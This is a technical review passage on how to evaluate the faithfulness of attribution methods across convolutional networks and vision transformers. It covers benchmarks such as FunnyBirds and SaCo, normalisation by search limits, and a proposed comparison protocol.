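Removing a part from a rendered picture requires no fill value, because the renderer can leave the part out and draw whatever is behind it. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) uses this method with a dataset of 50 artificial bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. It has 50,000 training pictures and 500 test pictures.

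Half of the training pictures show birds with a random number of parts missing. When such a picture fits several species, the training target treats all of them as equally correct. Because the networks were trained on birds without wings or a beak, their confidence should fall only as far as the missing parts justify. VGG16, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 all started from ImageNet weights and had nearly the same training recipe. Each classified at least 98% of the test pictures correctly.

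Two of the measures bear most directly on faithfulness. The correctness score compares the order of the parts in the map with the order of the logit drops when each part is removed. With $\bar\rho$ the mean rank correlation, it is

$$\text{SD} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\bar\rho$$

so 0.5 is the level of chance. The deletion check removes all the parts that the map marks as important and counts how often the prediction changes. It is the measure closest to an ordinary deletion test. Higher is better for both:

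| Method | Correctness, VGG16 | Correctness, ResNet-50 | Correctness, ViT-B/16 | Deletion check, VGG16 | Deletion check, ResNet-50 | Deletion check, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Integrated Gradients, absolute values | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| RISE | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| LIME | – | – | – | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
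| Input × Gradient | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Attention rollout | – | – | 0.76 | – | – | 0.82 |
| Chefer LRP | – | – | 0.74 | – | – | 0.89 |

On the deletion check, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 score nearly the same. No method's score differs by more than 0.07 between the two models, and their averages over the six shared methods are 0.78 and 0.79. The large gap in deletion scores between ResNet-50 and ViT-Base on ImageNet does not appear here.

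Four of the five shared methods score higher on correctness for ViT-B/16 than for ResNet-50. The ViT scored below ResNet-50 on the ImageNet single-deletion test, although both tests use familiar removals and rank correlations. VGG16 scores higher than ResNet-50 on both. The tests differ in their images, the size and shape of what they remove, and the networks' final training. Any of these differences could explain why the ViT scores above ResNet-50 on one test and below it on the other, but a general weakness of attribution on transformers could not.

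The method rankings don't divide by architecture family either. For the five methods with a correctness score on all three networks, the rank correlation is 0.8 between VGG16 and ViT-B/16, 0.6 between ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, and only 0.1 between the two convolutional networks. With five methods, only identical rankings would give a statistically significant correlation. The ResNet-50 scores also lie within 0.06 of each other, so their order is uncertain.

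Hesse and colleagues conclude that Input × Gradient and Grad-CAM seem to work better on convolutional networks. For Grad-CAM, this conclusion is based on an average that also includes contrastivity, which tests whether maps for two different classes highlight the parts belonging to each. Grad-CAM's contrastivity score is 0.78 on ResNet-50 but 0.48, about chance, on the ViT. Its correctness score is higher on the ViT. Its ViT maps can therefore rank the parts fairly well for the correct class while hardly changing when the user asks about another class.

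RISE uses only a network's outputs, so a change in how it computes attributions can't explain why its score is 0.56 on ResNet-50 and 0.79 on ViT-B/16. The difference might come from its black masks, because the networks learned to handle missing parts but not black regions, and ResNet-50 tolerates black regions worse than ViT-B/16 does. RISE's score of 0.73 on VGG-16 makes this explanation less convincing, since VGG-16 also showed strong missingness bias in experiments by Jain and colleagues.

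FunnyBirds allows clean removals, but its birds are cartoon-like objects with five separable parts, and a network may use simpler evidence on them than on photographs. The parts may also be redundant, because two or three are often enough to identify a bird among only 50 species.

### Faithfulness Correlation on eight networks

The benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues covers more architectures than any of these. Eleven of its 13 methods run on all eight networks. Its two faithfulness measures correlate attribution with changes in output separately within each image, so a uniform increase in all the output drops doesn't affect them.

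Faithfulness Correlation replaces 224 randomly chosen pixels, adds up their attribution scores and records the change in the network's output. It does this 20 times per image and correlates the sums with the changes. The average correlation for every combination of attribution method and network lies between −0.072 and 0.085.

This result is close to what chance would produce. The correlation between two unrelated series of 20 numbers varies around zero with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{19} = 0.23$, and Nishankar and colleagues report standard deviations of 0.22 to 0.25 across pictures. Replacing 0.4% of the pixels at random probably changes the output very little, and any two random sets of 224 pixels will have similar total attribution, so the test has little to detect.

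Averaging over many pictures should still reveal small real differences. With 1,000 pictures, chance alone would give the averages a standard deviation of about 0.007. The 90 published averages have a standard deviation of 0.031, which is too large for chance with 1,000 pictures but close to the 0.033 expected with 50. The localisation results also suggest 50 pictures. All 33 Pointing Game scores for PVT-v2, MobileViT-v2 and EfficientViT-B1 are even hundredths, such as 0.62, 0.64 and 0.66. A hit rate over 50 pictures is always an even hundredth, whereas with 1,000 pictures about half of the scores should be odd hundredths. At least some of the published results may therefore come from fewer pictures than the paper describes.

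### What the Friedman test can show

Nishankar and colleagues rank the 11 shared methods on each of the eight networks, then use a Friedman test to check whether each measure consistently ranks some methods higher than others. For Faithfulness Correlation, p = 0.57. They interpret this as a genuine null result, meaning that this measure does not distinguish between the methods.

The Friedman test detects only a ranking of methods that the networks share. If each network had a clear ranking of its own but these rankings were unrelated, the test would also give a high p-value. A high p-value therefore can't distinguish noise from complete reversals between architectures. The variation between pictures is better evidence that Faithfulness Correlation is mostly noise.

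The Friedman statistic $\chi^2$ also gives the mean rank correlation between all pairs of networks. For k methods and N networks, it is

$$\bar\rho = \frac{\chi^2/(k-1) - 1}{N-1}$$

The benchmark's headline figure for how well rankings transfer across architectures is 0.35, calculated from the Pointing Game's $\chi^2$ of 34.6. The Pointing Game measures localisation, not faithfulness. The same formula gives −0.02 for Faithfulness Correlation and 0.18 for Faithfulness Estimate, the benchmark's two faithfulness measures.

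### Faithfulness Estimate and Grad-CAM

Faithfulness Estimate takes pixels in order of their attribution scores, 448 at a time, and correlates each group's attribution with the change in the output. The Friedman test for this measure gives p = 0.011, or 0.055 after correction for testing five measures. Nishankar and colleagues call this inconclusive because a test on eight networks has little power. A significant result would have meant that the networks partly share a ranking of attribution methods, so the corrected p-value is weak evidence that rankings transfer between networks.

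The scores of some methods change considerably:

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | MaxViT-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.229 | 0.013 | 0.052 | −0.093 |
| RISE | 0.170 | 0.089 | 0.027 | 0.065 |
| Occlusion | 0.160 | 0.079 | −0.045 | 0.153 |
| Gradient | 0.138 | −0.050 | 0.159 | 0.307 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.107 | −0.034 | 0.030 | −0.328 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.035 | 0.016 | 0.079 | −0.056 |

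Grad-CAM ranks first of 11 methods on ResNet-50, sixth on ViT-B/16 and eighth on MaxViT-S. About half of its drop in score from ResNet-50 to ViT-B/16 is common to the other methods, since the average score over all 11 falls from 0.104 to −0.002.

The rank correlation is 0.49 between ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, −0.07 between ResNet-50 and Swin-B, and −0.06 between ViT-B/16 and Swin-B. ViT-B/16 therefore agrees better with the convolutional network than with the other transformer. GradientSHAP's results need caution because nearly all of its values for models other than ResNet-50 have a zero in the third decimal place, which is not true of any other method. Without GradientSHAP, the correlation between ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 is 0.62.

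Taking absolute values of every map before the tests affects some methods more than others. Suppose deleting three regions changes the output by −3, −1 and +2, so that the third region counts against the class. A correct signed map scores the regions 3, 1 and −2, and its correlation with the drops in output is 1. Taking absolute values changes the scores to 3, 1 and 2 and lowers the correlation to 0.40. Grad-CAM and RISE maps have no negative values, so this step doesn't change them. In the single-deletion test on ResNet-50, Hesse and colleagues found that absolute values lowered the score of Integrated Gradients from 0.196 to 0.111, which moved it from above RISE to below it. In the incremental-deletion test, absolute values raised the same method's score from 0.162 to 0.264.

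The networks' unequal sizes are another confound, because the ResNets' single-deletion scores show that depth and width alone can lower measured faithfulness. Nishankar and colleagues therefore limit their conclusions to the direction in which methods fail.

### Random maps on vision transformers

A high score on a faithfulness test is weak evidence that a method is faithful if random maps also score well. *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether they do on ViT-B, ViT-L and DeiT-B, with ten attribution methods and four common measures. Three of the measures remove the highest-scored pixels first, and the fourth removes the lowest-scored first. Maps of random numbers did about as well as some advanced methods on all four measures, and sometimes better. In one example, removing the top 30% of pixels lowered the class probability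 by more than 0.9, whether the map came from an advanced method, raw attention or random numbers.

The shape of the deleted regions may explain much of this. Wu and colleagues draw a random score for every pixel, so the pixels deleted under the random map are scattered over the whole picture, which damages nearly every token at once. Most of the other maps start with one score per token, so the deleted regions are compact. A fairer control would draw one random score per patch. When Jain and colleagues removed whole patches from a ViT-S, a random map changed far fewer predictions than the network's own map.

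Wu and colleagues propose the Salience-guided Faithfulness Coefficient (SaCo) to replace cumulative removal. SaCo sorts the pixels by attribution score, divides them into ten equal groups and replaces one group at a time with the picture's mean value. For each pair of groups, it adds the difference in attribution if the group with the higher attribution causes the larger drop in probability, and subtracts that difference otherwise. It then divides the total by the sum of all the differences.

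For example, three groups have total attributions of 5, 3 and 1, and removing them lowers the probability by 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2. Removing the first group lowers the probability more than removing either of the others, as expected, so those two comparisons add 5 − 3 = 2 and 5 − 1 = 4. Removing the second group lowers it less than removing the third, so that comparison subtracts 3 − 1 = 2. The result is (2 + 4 − 2)/(2 + 4 + 2) = 0.5.

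Random maps score close to zero on SaCo. On ImageNet, averaged over the three transformers, Integrated Gradients scores 0.165 and Grad-CAM 0.114. Attention from the last layer alone scores 0.184. Combining attention from all layers, as rollout does, raises this to 0.245, but adding gradients to the last layer raises it more, to 0.378. The best method combines attention from all layers with gradients and scores 0.456.

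SaCo separates the effects of early and late deletions, but it still fills deleted regions with content unfamiliar to the model, measures changes in probability and leaves holes whose shape depends on the attribution method. Its score also depends on the spacing between a map's attribution values. Squaring the attributions in the example to 25, 9 and 1 keeps their order but raises the SaCo score from 0.5 to 0.67. The number of groups can also change a method's rank. ATTCAT, an attention method, ranks sixth of ten with five groups and second with 20.

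Wu and colleagues tested no convolutional networks, so their results can't show that poor separation from random maps is specific to transformers. The ImageNet benchmark by Kowsar and colleagues suggests that it also occurs in convolutional networks. On ResNet-50, their near-random method had a slightly better deletion score than the plain gradient and a much better one than Grad-CAM.

### Disagreement between tests on one transformer

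A ranking of attribution methods can also change with the measure used. *Explainability and Evaluation of Vision Transformers* (Stassin, Corduant et al., 2023) compared measures of faithfulness, robustness and complexity on a single network, ViT-B/16. It used Kendall's coefficient, which is based on how many pairs of methods two measures rank in the same order. Even measures meant to capture the same property agreed little or not at all, and the faithfulness measures hardly distinguished between methods.

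Wu and colleagues found somewhat better agreement, with a mean correlation of 0.48 among four existing measures. But those four are close variants of one procedure, and SaCo's correlation with them is only 0.18 to 0.22. In their tests, Integrated Gradients ranked best on the three measures that remove the highest-scored pixels first and worst on the one that removes the lowest-scored pixels first.

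Stassin and colleagues argue that averaging such measures is unjustified. Their objection also applies to Klein and colleagues' combined rankings, which stayed mostly the same across architectures.

### How much of a reversal may be noise

Random error makes two rankings look less alike than they are. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the reliabilities of the scores on two networks, meaning the correlation between repeated measurements on each, then approximately

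$$\rho_{\text{observed}} = \rho_{\text{true}}\sqrt{r_1 r_2}$$

If repeated measurements correlate at only 0.5 on each network, the measured rankings of the two networks will correlate at about 0.5 even if the true rankings are identical. The deletion correlation of 0.41 between ResNet-50 and ViT-Base could therefore be consistent with identical true rankings, if repeated measurements on each network correlated at about 0.41.

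The choice of images can't have made them that low. With several thousand images, the standard error of a deletion score on ViT-Base was about 0.002, while the standard deviation across methods was 0.035, so the scores' reliability across image samples is above 0.99. The reliability of Faithfulness Correlation is probably close to zero, so we can't conclude anything about transfer from its rankings.

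Variation between training runs is a separate source of error, and most benchmarks use only one trained copy of each network. Hesse and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50 with five random seeds and found rank correlations of at least 0.996, but every run started from the same pretrained weights. FunnyBirds gives a rougher estimate from two training runs per network. Between runs, deletion-check scores on ViT-B/16 changed by 0.10 for Integrated Gradients and 0.13 for Input × Gradient, compared with at most 0.07 on VGG16 and ResNet-50. Both ViT-B/16 changes are larger than any difference between ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 on that check. Hesse and colleagues also found the transformer less stable in general. The two methods may have kept their order if their scores moved in the same direction, but the published differences don't show direction.

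Some changes are too large to dismiss in this way, and Grad-CAM's is the clearest. Yet their direction depends on the test:

| Test | Grad-CAM's rank on ResNet-50 | Grad-CAM's rank on ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion, Kowsar and colleagues | 1 of 11 | 1 of 11 |
| Deletion, Kowsar and colleagues | 11 of 11 | 4 of 11 |
| Faithfulness Estimate, Nishankar and colleagues | 1 of 11 | 6 of 11 |
| FunnyBirds correctness, Hesse and colleagues | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

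The deletion test moves Grad-CAM up seven places on the transformer, while Faithfulness Estimate moves it down five. Random error in one study wouldn't explain these opposite shifts. The tests measure different things, and the studies don't all compute Grad-CAM on a ViT the same way. For example, Nishankar and colleagues use the input to the last block, while FunnyBirds follows the earlier transformer code by Chefer and colleagues.

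## How to compare explanation methods across model families

A claim about attribution methods on different networks can mean four things, and each needs different evidence. The examples here come from the ImageNet benchmark by Kowsar and colleagues:

| Claim | Example | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Method X beats method Y on one model | Guided IG beats Blur IG on ViT-Base | The same pictures and fill value for both methods, and enough pictures to separate their means |
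| X beats Y on both models | Guided IG beats Blur IG on ViT-Base and on ResNet-50 | The same evidence on each model, and methods that compute the same thing on both |
| X is more faithful on model A than on model B | Guided IG is more faithful on ResNet-50 than on ViT-Base | A common scale for the two models' scores |
| Model A is easier to explain than model B | ResNet-50 is easier to explain than ViT-Base | A common scale, and a set of methods that favours neither model |

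Guided IG beats Blur IG on both deletion and insertion, on both networks. The 11 methods form 55 pairs, and the same method wins both tests on both networks in only 17 of them. In the other 16 of those 17, the loser is the plain gradient, Random Direction IG or Occlusion. Someone who works with both networks can use these scores to rule out those three methods, but the scores give little help in choosing among the rest.

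In the EvalAttAI test by Nielsen and colleagues, the Bayesian network was consistently the easiest to explain with the plain gradient, but robust networks in general had no such advantage. A claim that one model is easier to explain than another therefore needs to specify at least the explanation method.

### Guided IG on a common scale

Guided IG has a deletion score of 0.038 on ResNet-50 and 0.068 on ViT-Base, so its maps look more faithful on ResNet-50. But the near-random method, Random Direction IG, scores 0.082 on ResNet-50 and 0.169 on ViT-Base. The share by which Guided IG improves on it is

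$$1 - \frac{0.038}{0.082} = 54\%, \qquad 1 - \frac{0.068}{0.169} = 60\%$$

and now its maps look more faithful on ViT-Base. If the published margins are standard deviations over pictures, the gap between 54% and 60% is about four standard errors, so the choice of pictures doesn't explain it.

The reversal is still fragile because Random Direction IG is only a proxy for a true random order. The reversal holds only if the random-order score on ViT-Base is more than 1.79 times the score on ResNet-50, and the ratio is 2.06 with Random Direction IG. If the true random-order score on ResNet-50 were 0.095 rather than 0.082, and the ViT-Base score stayed the same, the reversal would disappear. Measuring the true random-order scores requires only more runs of the network.

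The choice of scale can also change which model a method appears to do better on. On insertion, Guided IG scores 0.279 on ResNet-50 and 0.390 on ViT-Base, while Random Direction IG, a near-random baseline, scores 0.149 and 0.240. Guided IG does better on ResNet-50 if its score is divided by the baseline's (1.87 against 1.63), but better on ViT-Base if its gain over the baseline is taken as a share of the largest possible gain, up to a perfect score of 1 (20% against 15%). Neither scale is wrong, so the tester has to pick one before seeing the results.

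A random-order score fixes only one end of the scale and doesn't show how well the best possible map would score on each network.

### Limits found by search

Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, look for both ends. They work with language models, where the test removes words instead of pixels and records s, the average drop in the output. For each text and model, they search for the removal orders with the smallest and the largest average drop, and rescale:

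$$\bar{s} = \frac{s - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}}$$

When the test removes the highest-scored words first, 1 is the best possible result and 0 the worst.

Two small models with four inputs each show how far the limits can differ. The first outputs 0.7 if input 1 or 2 is present, plus 0.3 if input 3 or 4 is present. The second adds the same amounts only if both inputs in a pair are present. As inputs are removed one at a time, the average drop in output can range from 0.325 to 0.6 on the first model and from 0.65 to 0.925 on the second. An average drop of 0.6 is therefore the best possible result on the first model but lower than the worst possible result on the second.

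Edin and colleagues found similar differences in real networks. On short reviews, the upper limit was around 0.3 for one RoBERTa model and 0.8 for one BERT model. Across 12 models and five datasets, normalising changed the order of the models much more than the order of the methods. Kendall's coefficient between the rankings before and after was 0.81 to 0.99 for methods, but as low as 0.25 for models. Normalising can't change the order of the methods on a single text, but their order by average score can shift slightly because texts with a narrow range gain weight. Comparisons between two models therefore need this correction, while comparisons between two methods on one model hardly do. Edin and colleagues didn't test image classifiers, but the same arithmetic applies to them.

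The search is expensive. They count N! runs for an exact answer with N inputs, but this is more than necessary. The output depends only on which inputs are missing, not on the order in which they went, so the tester can run each of the $2^N$ subsets once and then compute the best order from the stored outputs. For larger N, they use beam search, which keeps the B best partial orders at each step and needs about $BN^2$ runs for both limits. On images this comes to:

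| Grid | Patches | Runs per picture, exact | Runs, B = 5 | Runs, B = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 16 | 65,536 | 1,280 | 256,000 |
| 7 × 7 | 49 | 6 × 10¹⁴ | 12,005 | 2.4 million |
| 14 × 14 | 196 | 10⁵⁹ | 192,080 | 38 million |

At 1,000 runs per second, the exact limits on a 4 × 4 grid take about a minute per picture.

A narrow search can miss the limit, especially on a redundant network. In the first small model, either input of a pair is enough, so removing any single input changes nothing and a greedy search (B = 1) picks its first input arbitrarily. If it starts with input 3, it goes on to input 4 and ends with an average drop of 0.4 instead of 0.6. Edin and colleagues needed a beam of 1,000 on news articles but only 5 on their other datasets, and they suspect that redundant inputs like these are the cause. If the search underestimates the upper limit more on a redundant network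 than on another, the redundant network's maps look better than they are in the comparison. To guard against such errors, Edin and colleagues double the beam until the limits stop changing.

### A trained estimate of the best score

*Learn to Rank* uses less computation to estimate what scores are achievable on images. Its method, AHA, trains a second network to produce maps with good deletion and insertion scores for one particular classifier. A few gradient steps can then refine the map for each picture. The paper applies AHA to ViT-B/16, ViT-B/32 and the convolutional network ConvNeXt-Small, with the same pictures and fill values.

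With the same fill in both tests, the insertion score minus the deletion score is zero on average for a random order. Dividing Grad-CAM's difference by that of refined AHA, the best method on all three networks by this measure, therefore gives a rough normalised score:

| Network | Grad-CAM, insertion minus deletion | Refined AHA | Grad-CAM's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Small | 0.352 | 0.450 | 78% |
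| ViT-B/32 | 0.296 | 0.482 | 61% |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.212 | 0.527 | 40% |

Grad-CAM comes closest to the best known maps on the convolutional network, ConvNeXt-Small. But the gap between the two transformers (21 points) is larger than the gap between ConvNeXt-Small and ViT-B/32 (17 points), so patch size or Grad-CAM's setup could matter as much as the model family. The figures also come from only one trained copy of each network.

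AHA's and MDA's scores aren't true limits either. MDA searches for the best patch order separately for each picture, which took 13.6 seconds per picture on ViT-B/16. On MDA's own test protocol, its deletion score of 0.232 was worse than Integrated Gradients' 0.222, while refined AHA reached 0.131. Maps with a score for every pixel can rank pixels inside a patch, so a search over patches can set a limit only for maps averaged over the same patches.

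### What normalising can't repair

Normalising removes differences between networks in the range of scores, but not in how much early and late steps affect the score. The toy models A and B use the same evidence, but B also reacts to the fill. After normalising, the correct map scores 1 on both. A map that removes the patches in the order 1, 4, 3, 2 scores 0.60 on A and 0.70 on B, and one with the order 3, 1, 2, 4 scores 0.70 on A and 0.60 on B. These differences come entirely from B's response to the fill.

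The limits can also make the comparison unfair. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that a search can optimise such a test directly and find removal orders that change the prediction most but no longer reflect how the model works. The results in *Learn to Rank* suggest that this happens. On 5,000 pictures and ViT-B/16, MDA beat TIS, a method that drops sets of tokens, by 0.059 on insertion minus deletion. On the equivalent measure with ROAD's fill, MDA lost to TIS by 0.045, and unrefined AHA's lead over TIS shrank from 0.151 to 0.012. Part of the gain from optimisation is therefore specific to the fill, and if one network is more vulnerable to such optimisation, faithful maps on that network will look worse after normalising.

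Some differences remain unexplained. DecompX, the best attribution method in tests by Edin and colleagues, had a normalised score of 0.75 on a BERT model and 0.44 on a RoBERTa model trained on the same film reviews. They suspect that RoBERTa violates assumptions common to most attribution methods, such as independence between inputs, but they didn't test this.

More recent proposals either make a smaller correction or adapt the network. A 2025 method cited by Cai and colleagues normalises the average drop by the model's confidence on the intact input, which corrects the height of the curve but not its shape. Cai and colleagues keep the highest-scored pixels, remove the rest, and fine-tune only the network's last layer on the altered pictures, so the layers that the map explains stay mostly unchanged. With 10% of the data and 10% of the training epochs, this is about 100 times faster than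 full retraining. The resulting accuracy still depends on how much the fill disrupts each network's frozen layers, so the test is better suited to comparing methods on one network than to comparing networks.

### A comparison that a reader could run

1. Take at least four networks from each family, similar in size and trained with the same recipe. With one network per family, a difference could come from training, size or chance.
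2. Use the same pictures for all networks, and keep only those for which every network predicts the same class. Each map then explains the same class, and no network gets easier pictures.
3. Fix and publish the settings of every method, including the target layer, the reference image and the treatment of negative scores. A change in any of these can turn one method into another.
4. Average each map over a 7 × 7 grid and paint over whole squares of 32 × 32 pixels. Every method then makes holes of the same shape, and the squares line up with the tokens of ViTs that use 16- or 32-pixel patches.
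5. Run deletion and insertion with black, mean colour and blur, and report each separately. An advantage that appears with only one fill says more about the fill than about the map.
6. Score ten random orders per picture for each network and fill. This shows how far the curves fall whatever the map.
7. Record the logit and the probability at every step. One run provides both, and they can disagree about whether a region helps the class.
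8. Search a 4 × 4 grid for the exact limits on about 100 pictures, with the maps averaged over the same grid. This shows whether a low score reflects a poor map or a network on which no map can score well.
9. Resample the pictures to get intervals, drawing the same sample for all methods and networks. The pairing removes variation that comes from some pictures being easy for every network.
10. Compute the rank correlation between every pair of networks, with an interval, and compare the values within families with those between families. If rankings differ just as much within a family, the family isn't the reason.

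With eight networks, ten methods and 1,000 pictures, steps 4 to 7 need about 35 million runs, or ten hours at 1,000 runs per second. The search in step 8 adds 15 hours for each fill. The coarse grid hides any advantage a method has in fine detail.

Comparing two families takes at least four networks from each for the p-value to fall below 0.05. If the family makes no difference, every way of dividing the networks into two equal groups is equally likely to give the largest gap between groups. With three networks per family there are ten such divisions, so the p-value can't go below 0.1. With four there are 35, so it can go as low as about 0.03.

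Changing the fill value can shift a method's score without changing the rankings much. In *Learn to Rank*, switching from black to blur raised the deletion score of Integrated Gradients on ViT-B/16 from 0.156 to 0.227, but only two neighbours swapped places in the ranking of the eight existing methods. Rankings were much less stable in the experiments by Picard and colleagues, so it isn't safe to assume that they will hold when the fill changes.

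A region can raise a class's logit but lower its probability, because softmax compares classes. Suppose a region raises the logit of "cat" from 2 to 3 and that of "dog" from 0 to 2. If these are the only two classes, the probability of "cat" falls from 0.88 to 0.73. Cai and colleagues call such a region a weak positive contributor. A map computed from logits will rank it high, and a deletion test that records probabilities will then lower the map's score, even though the ranking is correct for the logit.

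The interval around a rank correlation depends on what the tester wants to generalise to. Resampling images shows how stable the correlation is for the particular methods tested. If those methods are treated as a sample of possible methods, the uncertainty is far greater. On this second assumption, with 11 methods, the approximate 95% interval is −0.27 to 0.82 for the deletion correlation of 0.41 between ResNet-50 and ViT-Base, and 0.52 to 0.96 for the insertion correlation of 0.86.

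### Choosing a method for each architecture

Kowsar and colleagues conclude from their benchmark that users should choose a method to suit the architecture and the type of image, and they publish a selection guide. Jia and colleagues, in their study of wafer inspection, similarly favour methods close to each network's own mechanism. The general idea is reasonable, because several methods do compute different things on different networks. The specific advice in the guide has much weaker support. It relies on average ranks that often differ between the main table and the supplement:

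| Setting | Method in the guide | Its rank, main table | Its rank, supplement | Best rank in the supplement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, natural images | SmoothGrad | 4.50 | 4.83 | Guided Backpropagation, 3.83 |
| ViT-Base, natural images | Grad-CAM | 2.17 | 3.33 | Grad-CAM and IG + SmoothGrad, 3.33 |
| CLIP, natural images | SmoothGrad | 2.83 | 5.50 | IG-IDGI, 3.33 |
| ResNet-50, ultrasound | Gradient | 3.83 | 5.50 | Occlusion, 3.83 |

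SmoothGrad isn't the best method for natural images on ResNet-50 in either table. The guide recommends it for them by citing its "rank 1", which is its overall rank across domains. Weighting each domain by its number of datasets reproduces the published order of all 11 methods, so the overall rank is based on 11 datasets, ten of which are medical. For ultrasound, the guide recommends the gradient, which the supplement ranks below Random Direction IG, the method the benchmark includes as a lower bound.

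Grad-CAM on ViT-Base is the guide's best-supported choice, but it depends on counting the identical PIC and AIC columns as two metrics. Counting them as one puts IG + SmoothGrad first, with an average rank of 3.6, compared with 3.8 for both Grad-CAM and Guided IG.

The guide also recommends different methods for ViT-Base and CLIP, although both are ViT-B models. Its own results therefore show that the architecture isn't enough to choose a method. Kowsar and colleagues tell users to check the recommendations on their own network and type of image before relying on them, and that part of the advice is sound.

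The alternative is to use methods that work on every architecture. Occlusion and RISE already do, and AHA uses the same training procedure for ConvNeXt as for ViT. However, AHA requires training a new explainer for each classifier, which took about 4.5 hours on four GPUs for ViT-B/16. On ConvNeXt-Small, refined AHA had a much better deletion score than Grad-CAM (0.158 against 0.275) but a slightly worse insertion score (0.608 against 0.627).

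Using one explainer for several networks would be even more convenient. When *Learn to Rank* applied an explainer trained for ViT-B/32 to ViT-B/16, the insertion-minus-deletion score fell by only 9%, from 0.715 to 0.650. The paper attributes this small drop to related networks relying on similar parts of the object. The drop could equally be small because the explainer mostly outlines objects and depends little on the network.

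A map that doesn't draw on the network it explains can look right and still miss what the prediction depends on. In another experiment in the paper, the researchers fine-tuned a ViT-B/16 on pictures in which every pair of sunglasses came with a small white circle, until it classified all test pictures of sunglasses with a circle correctly. The explainer trained on the original ViT-B/16 highlighted the usual features of the class and missed the circle. The circle appeared in the map only after several refinement steps with the fine-tuned network.

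Whether an explanation method needs to work across model families depends on the task. Someone explaining a single network can test a handful of methods on it in a few hours, and it doesn't matter whether those methods work on other networks. Comparing families requires the same calculation for each network. Occlusion, RISE and Integrated Gradients with a stated reference image meet this requirement, but Grad-CAM and the versions of relevance propagation meet it only for some pairs of networks and target layers.
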